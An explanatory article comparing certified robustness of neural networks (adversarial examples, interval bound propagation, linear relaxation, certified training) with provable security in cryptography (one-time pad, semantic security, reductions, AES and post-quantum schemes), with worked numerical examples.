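# Certified robustness of neural networks compared with provable security in cryptography

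## Adversarial examples and the turn to proofs

Researchers in certified robustness, a branch of machine learning, prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. In the older practice of provable security, cryptographers prove that anyone able to break a cipher or signature scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Both fields rely on theorems instead of a list of failed attacks. The theorems differ greatly in how much they cover, and comparing them can help show how useful a mathematical guarantee about an AI system could be.

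In machine learning, the demand for proofs grew out of the discovery that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, label it wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, a Google network of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they shifted the picture's colour values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures, notes that a human sees no change. The altered panda is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. According to NIST (2025), the US standards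 institute, researchers had shown the same weakness in spam filters by 2004, and two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013.

Random noise of the same size would have done almost nothing to the panda, and a little arithmetic shows why the chosen change did so much. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which makes 150,528 values, and a very simple model that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If an attacker moves every value by 1/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total shifts by 5.9. If the attacker picks the directions at random, nearly all the shifts cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough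 like this simple model for the same trick to work on them. In a deep network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives, for each input value, the direction and rate at which changing it increases the network's error. The recipe takes one line:

altered input = original input + ε × (sign of the gradient)

where ε is the size of the step. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

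### Distances, balls and kinds of accuracy

A network's robustness to adversarial examples can be judged only against a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets out the usual choices. The attacker may want any wrong answer or only a particular one. For example, a malware writer wants a filter to pass a malicious file and gains nothing if it flags harmless ones. The paper advises assuming that the attacker can study both the network and its defence, which is called the white-box setting. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers may keep the keys secret but must assume the enemy knows the design.

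The attacker can usually change an input only up to a fixed distance. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation ball around an image is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of it, called the radius.

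The l-infinity and l2 distances limit an attacker's changes to an image in different ways. An l-infinity radius of 1/255 lets the attacker change every value by at most one step of an 8-bit file. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by one step gives an l2 distance of about 1.5. But an l2 radius of 1.5 would also let the attacker change only two values, each from 0 to 1.

A ball of either kind only roughly represents the changes that a person would not notice. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited", and real attackers have other options, such as the stickers on road signs that NIST describes. Carlini and colleagues still consider the balls a sensible place to begin, because a network that fails inside them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. The balls are also defined exactly, which matters a great deal for proofs.

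A certificate is a proof that a model's answer is constant over the perturbation ball around one input. Constant does not mean correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the point with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input: every input gets a certificate, and the classifier is useless. They add that an adversarial example can have a certificate of its own, since all the inputs near it may share its wrong label. For this reason researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Between the two lies accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs on which the model stays correct against whatever attacks somebody has tried. For the same model and the same ball,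 the order is fixed:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

Researchers want to know a network's true worst-case accuracy, but it is usually too hard to compute. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and proofs give a lower bound.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 32.7% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes, the figures are 85.4% clean and 44.3% certified at radius 0.75. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the customary l-infinity radii: 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The large MNIST radii are less impressive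 than they look, because MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white and people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

### Defences that did not last

Before certified defences existed, researchers relied on empirical defences, for which the only evidence was that the attacks tried so far had failed. Many were soon broken. Stronger attacks defeated defensive distillation, an early defence that trained one network on the outputs of another. A later defence, which transformed images before classifying them, was broken after five days.

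In the best-known re-examination of unproven defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine had been claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Some added a non-differentiable step to the network, some added randomness, and some ran so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. In each case the adversarial examples still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. Where a step had no gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the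 seven defences completely and one partially, while staying within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as its designers measured it | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
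| Cutting up, compressing or rebuilding the image first | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image to a more typical one nearby) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

An attack over many more random choices broke the random resizing defence, though the defence's designers had considered such an attack and dismissed it as computationally impossible.

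Two of the nine defences held up as claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training, in which the network is trained to classify adversarial examples correctly. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031, about 8/255. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, still call this method the benchmark for robust training. Its survival is evidence in its favour, but the other seven defences had also withstood the attacks first tried on them.

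Testing improved after the failures of 2018, but new defences kept failing. The accepted remedy for careless testing was the adaptive attack, which the tester designs against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defences whose designers had tried such attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences. Most of these defences added no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately destroyed its gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier that such defences could be circumvented. Tramèr and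 colleagues concluded that no fixed set of tests is enough, because each defence needs an attack built by hand.

Better testing has limited value. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker may go straight to the failing case instead of sampling at random. As recently as 2025, NIST described the field as having a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

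### Bounding every attack at once

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They proposed calculating an upper bound on the damage that any allowed perturbation of an input could do, instead of searching for the worst one.

Robustness is easy to prove for the simple model with weights of size 0.01. Suppose it answers "panda" whenever its total is above zero. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can lower the total by at most ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which came to 5.9 for ε = 1/255. A picture with a total of 7 is therefore safe from every attack of that size, including attacks nobody has invented yet, because its total cannot fall below 1.1. A picture with a total of 5 has no certificate, and the attack on it succeeds. For a model this simple, every picture without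 a certificate can be attacked successfully.

When a network has a hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between input and output, the effect of changing one input value depends on all the others. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to the gradient elsewhere in the ball of allowed changes around it. Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the gradient over the whole ball. Computing its largest size exactly would have taken far too long, so they computed an overestimate, which may leave a safe image without a certificate but will never certify an unsafe one. Adversarial training can instead underestimate the danger, because the designer trains against the worst input that an attack has found, and a worse one may exist.

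The first results were modest. A network with a single hidden layer of 500 units classified handwritten digits with 4.2% error. Its certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%. The strongest attack tested raised the error to about 16%, so the true worst case lay between those two figures. A larger, adversarially trained network had already held its error to 11% against attacks three times that size, but without a proof. The certificate also could not simply be applied to an existing network, because the bound was meaningful only if the designer had made it small during training.

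Part of the weakness, however, lay in the proof. Later in 2018 the same three researchers, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, published a tighter method in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It lowered the guaranteed maximum error of a network trained by their first method from 35% to 20%, without any change to the network. The best attack produced an error of 15%. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, working at the same time, had already certified a four-layer network for recognizing digits with an error bound of 5.7%.

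Cryptography had been through a similar change. For centuries people designed ciphers and relied on them until somebody broke them. Cryptographers began to publish proofs of security with their schemes only in the last decades of the twentieth century. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini placed machine learning at an earlier stage, "crypto pre-Shannon", before ciphers had a mathematical theory. Carlini and colleagues also saw a difference between robustness proofs and cryptographic ones, because a robustness certificate covers only the images for which someone has computed it, while a user cares about the next image to arrive.

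## How a security proof in cryptography works

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of ciphers, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, he assumed that the enemy knows everything about the cipher except the key. A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting an encrypted message teaches the enemy nothing about its content, meaning that the probability the enemy assigns to each possible message does not change.

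Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. An enemy who intercepts a 0 cannot tell whether it means "yes" under key A or "no" under key B, and so learns nothing about the message.

The one-time pad does the same for longer messages. The message is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the key is an equally long string of random bits. The sender combines them position by position using XOR, which gives 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101, and the receiver XORs the ciphertext with the key to get the message back. The proof of perfect secrecy relies on the fact that, for any ciphertext and any message of the same length, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext. For example, 1101 could also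 have come from 0000 with the key 1101, or from 1111 with the key 0010. All sixteen four-bit keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext fits all sixteen messages equally well. Even unlimited computing power would not help the enemy, because the ciphertext gives no information about which of these messages was sent.

Shannon proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. With fewer keys, the enemy could decrypt the ciphertext with each one, and any message that never appeared could be ruled out. The key must therefore be about as long as the message, so two people who want to exchange a one-gigabyte video in perfect secrecy must first share a one-gigabyte key. They also need a new key for every message. American codebreakers read some 2,900 Soviet messages because Moscow had used some of its keys twice.

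### Security against a limited attacker

A cipher with a short key cannot be perfectly secret, since an attacker with unlimited time can try every key. The designer can only hope to make the attack take too long. This requires a large number of possible keys, but a large number proves very little about the cipher's security. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to search the keys of a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, but people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper by counting how often each letter appears.

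Shannon wrote that a designer must be sure "that no method whatever will break the system easily". One way he suggested was to build the cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. He thought the ideas involved were too imprecise to yield theorems. To prove such theorems, cryptographers first needed an exact definition of "breaking", and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied one in the 1980s, called semantic security.

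Textbooks usually present their definition as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length. A referee draws a random key, tosses a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message it contains. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage measures how far the real success rate is from that:

advantage = | probability of a correct guess − 1/2 |

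The game lets the attacker choose the messages, which real eavesdroppers can seldom do, because this makes the guarantee stronger. An attacker who could tell from a ciphertext only whether the message contained an even or an odd number of ones could submit one message of each kind and win every time. So if no attacker can win the game, no attacker can extract even a small fact about the message. The exception is the message's length, which the rules deliberately leave out. If the ciphertext of "yes" has three letters and the ciphertext of "no" has two, an eavesdropper can tell the answer from the length alone.

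A cipher is semantically secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing has a negligible advantage. Theorists define "feasible" and "negligible" in terms of a security parameter, a number the designer can raise, such as the key length. An attack is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the parameter. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below one divided by any fixed power of the parameter. The honest user's work must also grow no faster than some fixed power, so raising the parameter adds much less work for the user than for the attacker.

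### Turning an attack on the cipher into an attack on the generator

A stream cipher imitates the one-time pad with a short key. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. A 128-bit seed may be enough for a message of millions of bits. The sender XORs the message with the long string. The receiver, who knows the seed, produces the same string and undoes the XOR.

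The hard problem here is distinguishing the generator's output from truly random bits. A tester is a program that receives a string and answers "generated" or "random". A crude tester might count the 1s and answer "generated" if there are too many. The tester's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "generated" for generated strings and for random strings. The generator is secure if every feasible tester has a negligible advantage.

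If the generator is secure, then so is the stream cipher. Cryptographers prove this by a reduction, which is a recipe for turning any successful attack on the cipher into a solution of the hard problem. Suppose that some attacking program wins the two-message game against the stream cipher 60% of the time. Anyone can build a tester around it:

1. The tester receives a string, without knowing whether it is generated or random.
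2. It starts the attacking program, which submits two messages as it would in the game.
3. It tosses a coin to pick one of the messages, XORs that message with the string and gives the result to the attacking program.
4. If the attacking program guesses the message correctly, the tester answers "generated". Otherwise it answers "random".

When the string came from the generator, the attacking program is playing exactly the game that it is good at, and it guesses correctly 60% of the time. When the string is truly random, the attacking program is facing a one-time pad, and no program can beat 50% against that. The tester therefore answers "generated" for 60% of generated strings and for 50% of random ones, which gives it an advantage of 0.1. The attacking program's advantage was also 0.1, and the two are always equal:

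tester's advantage against the generator = attacker's advantage against the cipher

The tester does little work beyond running the attacking program. So if no feasible tester can gain more than a negligible advantage against the generator, no feasible attacker can do so against the cipher.

The recipe does not depend on how the attacking program works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as does the bound of Raghunathan and colleagues.

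Reductions can also be chained. An online casino might publish an encryption of the winning roulette number before the players bet. A player who bets on "even" wins 18 times in 37, or about 48.6% of the time. If studying the ciphertext noticeably raised a player's chances, an attacker could use that player to win the two-message game. The attacker would submit the true number and a dummy zero as the two messages, show the player the resulting ciphertext and see whether he won his bet. If the ciphertext encrypted the dummy, it would contain no information about the true number, so the player would still win only 18 times in 37. The casino's game is therefore safe if the cipher is secure, which in turn holds if the generator is secure.

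### The arithmetic of concrete security

An engineer cannot choose a key length from a theorem that only describes what happens as the security parameter grows. Concrete security replaces "feasible" and "negligible" with numbers by giving an upper bound on the probability that an attacker succeeds with a given amount of computation.

If an attacker can only guess a 128-bit key, there are 2^128 possibilities, so 2^80 guesses succeed with probability 2^80 / 2^128 = 2^−48, or about one in 281 trillion. A million machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need 38 years to make 2^80 guesses. The same machines could try every key of DES, an older standard cipher with 56-bit keys, in 72 seconds. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys and so doubles the attacker's work, while the user has only one more bit to store.

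This arithmetic must also include any loss in the reduction. The stream cipher's reduction loses nothing, because the two advantages are equal, but many others do lose something. Suppose an attacker sees the output of n generators with n separate seeds. In the standard proof, the cryptographer replaces the generated strings with random ones, one at a time. Each replacement can add at most the bound for a single generator, so the final bound is n times as large. With about a million seeds (2^20), a bound of 2^−48 weakens to 2^−28, or one in 268 million. To restore the original bound, a designer has to choose a longer seed.

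### What the proof takes for granted

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a security proof into four parts, and the stream cipher's proof has all four.

| Part | What it contains | For the stream cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the protocol | Every step, including how users choose their keys | Draw a fresh random seed for each message, stretch it, XOR |
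| Definitions | The attacker's goal, access and computing power | Guess which of two equally long messages is in a single ciphertext, in feasible time |
| Assumptions | The problems that the designer takes to be hard | No feasible tester can tell generated strings from random ones |
| Proof | An argument that a successful attack would make an assumption false | The tester built around the attacking program |

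Ideally, there is a fifth step, in which somebody tells the user accurately what the theorem guarantees. For the stream cipher, the guarantee is that an eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext per seed learns only the message's length, provided the generator is secure. The theorem does not guarantee protection against tampering. If an attacker flips a bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the message flips when the receiver decrypts it. A student who knew that an encrypted homework file began with "From:Alice" could change the name to "Molly" without knowing the key.

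Koblitz and Menezes say that "proof" in cryptography has a "conditional and contingent" meaning, and they would rather call it an argument. Faults in each of the four parts have let attackers break schemes with published proofs. Some theorists resented the criticism. Oded Goldreich, who wrote a standard work on the foundations of cryptography, replied to their first paper that rigorous analysis of this kind was the only approach compatible with science. Koblitz and Menezes also think that proofs are useful. A proof forces designers to be precise, and it rules out whole classes of attack so that testers can concentrate on the rest. An obstacle in the proof can also point to a real weakness in the design.

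Cryptographers find the assumption the hardest condition to remove from a security proof. The University of Otago course notes *PRGs and security* (2023) explain why using P and NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Whether a string came from a pseudorandom generator is a question in NP, because anyone with the seed can run the generator and compare. If P equalled NP, a computer could answer that question quickly without the seed, and no generator would be secure. An unconditional proof that a generator is secure would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which is a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Cryptographers instead assume that a few particular problems are hard and base their proofs on those assumptions.

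### Where trust in the assumptions comes from

In public-key cryptography, where people publish one key and keep another secret, proofs usually assume that a mathematical problem such as factoring large numbers is hard. Proofs for fast ciphers with a shared key often just assume that a particular design is secure. The best-known such design is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). An engineer can make a pseudorandom generator from AES by using the seed as the key and encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The stream cipher built from this generator is provably secure if AES is, but there is no proof that breaking AES would require solving an older problem.

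The evidence that AES is secure is that many people have tried to break it and failed. NIST chose it through an open competition in which entrants published their full designs and cryptographers, including the rival teams, tried to break them. NIST adopted the winner in 2001, and according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), few ciphers have had as much scrutiny since.

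The evidence that AES is secure comes from failed attempts to break it. Researchers had the same kind of evidence for their empirical defences of neural networks, most of which were soon broken, and a failed attack on one defence was little evidence that the next one was secure. There is far more evidence for AES, and because of the reductions, each failed attack on AES also supports the security of every scheme with a reduction to it.

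Cryptographers also learn from attacks that partly succeed. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer. In July 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved an attack on seven rounds. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports a speedup of 200 to 800 times, equivalent to shortening the key by about eight to ten bits. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson wrote that it was perhaps more significant that the model had found no stronger attack, and none at all on the full ten rounds.

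The other target in the same announcement did much worse. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic reports that the AI took 60 hours to find a serious weakness, a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had noticed. Aumasson says the attack cuts the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108, which makes it about a million times easier to break, though still impractical. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the news became public, according to the company newsletter *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, although they had known of the attack since June. Researchers had been able to look for attacks on HAWK only since 2022, while they have had a quarter of a century to do so for AES. A few years without a successful attack may also be weaker evidence of security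 now that an AI can search for one in days.

Users can guard against a false assumption by combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, so it is not a practical threat (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). A panel of cryptographers that reviewed it still advised organizations to use such combinations, so that one discovery cannot break everything. Many organizations already combine schemes. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm that rests on a different assumption.

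## Certifying a network by propagating bounds

A robustness certificate needs no unproven assumption like the ones behind AES or ML-KEM. It is calculated from the weights of one particular network, and its conclusion is true, barring bugs and rounding errors in the software. The calculation is hard for networks with many layers. Raghunathan and colleagues certified networks with one hidden layer by bounding the gradient. Most later methods for l-infinity balls start at the input and compute, layer by layer, which values each unit can take.

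The simplest of these methods is interval bound propagation (IBP). Every input value begins as an interval, from the original value minus the radius to the original value plus the radius. A linear layer multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. To get the lowest possible total, IBP takes the bottom of an input's interval where the weight is positive and the top where the weight is negative. For the highest possible total it does the opposite. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives the same rule in terms of the midpoint and half-width of each interval:

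new midpoint = sum of (weight × old midpoint) + constant

new half-width = sum of (size of weight × old half-width)

The half-widths depend on the size of each weight and not on its sign, so they add up and never cancel.

Most networks have ReLUs between their linear layers. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because a larger input never gives a smaller output, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval, so the interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2.

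The last layer produces a score for each class. An image gets a certificate if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

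score = h1 − h2 − 0.5

The network keeps its answer as long as the score is positive. For the input (2, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 1, so the score is 1.5.

With a radius of 0.3, x1 lies between 1.7 and 2.3, and x2 lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Their sum is then between 2.4 and 3.6 and their difference between 0.4 and 1.6. Everything is positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lowest score that IBP allows is 2.4 − 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is above zero, and the input gets its certificate. For a general radius r the calculation is

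lowest score according to IBP = (3 − 2r) − (1 + 2r) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4r

and this is positive only for radii below 0.375.

In fact, the network is safe for every radius below 0.75. When x1 is at least as large as x2, the score is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5, and x1 cancels out to leave 2·x2 − 0.5. The smallest possible x2 is 1 − r, so the true lowest score is 1.5 − 2r. IBP does not account for this cancellation because it bounds h1 and h2 separately, even though they share their inputs. At a radius of 0.5, its worst case combines h1 = 2, which requires x1 to be 1.5, with h2 = 2, which requires x1 to be 2.5, and no single input can meet both requirements.

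### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs that units share. Its best-known version, CROWN (2018), bounds each unit's value from below and above with two linear formulas in the inputs, instead of the two numbers that IBP stores. When we subtract the formulas for h1 and h2, x1 can cancel as it should.

The only obstacle is the bend in the ReLU at zero. If a unit's interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is a straight line there and the formula is exact. In the example, this holds up to a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 0.7, however, x1 − x2 can be anything from −0.4 to 2.4, and CROWN has to enclose the bent curve between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

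h2 ≤ (6/7) × (x1 − x2 + 0.4)

With this bound in place of h2, the score is at least 0.143·x1 + 1.857·x2 − 0.843. That formula is lowest at x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 0.3, where it equals −0.1. Because this value is negative, CROWN cannot certify the input, even though the true lowest score is 0.1 and the input is safe.

| Radius | Lowest score by IBP | Lowest score by linear relaxation | True lowest score |
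|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Certificates end at | 0.375 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

The extra precision is expensive. For every unit whose range it needs, CROWN traces a formula back through all the earlier layers.

Better lines would not help in this example. The tightest convex region (one without dents) that contains the ReLU's curve between −0.4 and 2.4 is a triangle, and the line above is its top edge. Verifiers use convex regions because a computer can efficiently find the lowest point of a linear formula over one. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues tested how much verifiers could gain from using the best possible convex region for each ReLU separately. Solving the resulting problems exactly took more than 22 years of processor time. The results were only slightly better than those of methods that need less computation,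 and a large gap to the best attacks remained. They called this a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to methods that relax one unit at a time, so a verifier has to consider several units together to get past it.

Semidefinite relaxation, the second method of Raghunathan and colleagues, does consider units together. It describes a ReLU with input z and output h by three conditions that only the true output meets: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h × (h − z) = 0. The products make the problem hard, so the method replaces each one with a new unknown. It arranges the unknowns in a square table and requires the table to be positive semidefinite, as every table of actual products is. The table also contains products of different units, which record how the units vary together. For their network of 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, the table has 1,285 rows and about 1.65 million entries. Doubling the size of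 the network quadruples the number of entries, and the time to solve the problem grows faster still.

### Splitting the problem into cases

The example is easy to solve exactly by splitting it into two cases, because the ReLU is linear in each. At a radius of 0.7, if x1 is at least x2, the score is 2·x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise, h2 is zero and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 1.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the input is safe.

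Verifiers automate this with branch and bound. They compute a bound by linear relaxation and stop if it proves the claim. Otherwise they pick a ReLU whose input could have either sign, split the problem into two cases and bound each one. They drop every case they prove safe and keep splitting the rest. The method is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. But each split can double the number of cases. Twenty undecided ReLUs allow about a million combinations, and a hundred allow more than 10^30.

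There is probably no way to avoid such growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks, where each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions like "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and one unit computes ReLU(C − A − B) for this condition. When the inputs are exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true), the unit outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Further units rule out values between 0 and 1, so the sum of the condition units is zero only for a solution of the puzzle. A fast way to verify that the sum never reaches zero would therefore be a fast way to decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

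Cryptographers use hard problems to keep attackers out, but in verification the hard problem falls to the defender.

Many real problems are far easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the July 2026 results of the annual competition for verifiers. Four entrants even solved all 100 of the logic puzzles encoded as networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place verifier, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple entrant, which tried an attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, settled 1,551.

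The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) to 138 million. A selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 at radius 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
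| Road-sign classifiers, most of whose weights are +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

ACAS Xu has only five inputs. When researchers first verified it, single problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Now α,β-CROWN solves many of them in about two seconds. In some of the VGG16 problems the attacker may change only one pixel, which makes them less impressive than they look, while others cover all 150,528 input values. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16 but were much harder to verify, partly because the people who set the problems had removed the images that simple linear relaxation could certify. Another entrant, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer problems, though it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in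 the competition. For the road signs, α,β-CROWN found no proofs, but in at least 36 of the 45 cases no proof was possible because an adversarial example existed.

### Training a network that can be certified

Even the best verifiers fail on most networks that were not trained for certification. In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained the same seven-layer network by many methods and ran a complete verifier on the resulting networks. For the adversarially trained versions, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each. These networks withstood attacks well, and many of those images may have been safe even though the verifier could not prove it.

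Certified training changes the network so that its robustness is easier to prove. The basic idea comes from robust optimisation, an older field in which a planner chooses the option with the best worst case. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) traces that field through finance and control engineering. Ideally, a network's designer would choose the weights that minimise the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are, on the worst input in each ball, but finding that input exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training can underestimate the loss on that input, while certified training uses a proven upper bound, which tends to overestimate it.

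Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used IBP for the bound. For each training image, they took the lowest score that IBP allowed for the correct class and the highest for every other class. They then adjusted the weights so that even this combination gave the right answer. The loss has two parts:

loss = κ × (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst scores that IBP allows)

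The original recipe lowers κ from 1 to 0 during training while increasing the radius from zero to its full size (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

Gowal and colleagues found that IBP's bounds can be very weak for an ordinary network, but that a network trained with them adapts until they are tight. The two-input example shows how this is possible. A network that computes ReLU(2·x2) − 0.5 gives the same score as the original around (2, 1), but without the cancellation that loosens IBP's bounds, so IBP certifies it all the way to a radius of 0.75. Mao and colleagues' figures show the same effect on a real network. Their IBP-trained network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 had 56.10% accuracy under attack and 55.99% certified accuracy, so the proofs covered nearly every image that the attacks could not break.

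The adaptation lowers clean accuracy. Since half-widths only add up, the network can keep them small only by using small weights or by keeping many ReLUs at zero. Mao and colleagues found fewer active units in certified networks. Such a network responds weakly to every small change in its input, including the fine details that separate a cat from a dog. The same network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.27% with ordinary training, 67.49% with IBP at radius 2/255, and 48.51% with IBP at radius 8/255.

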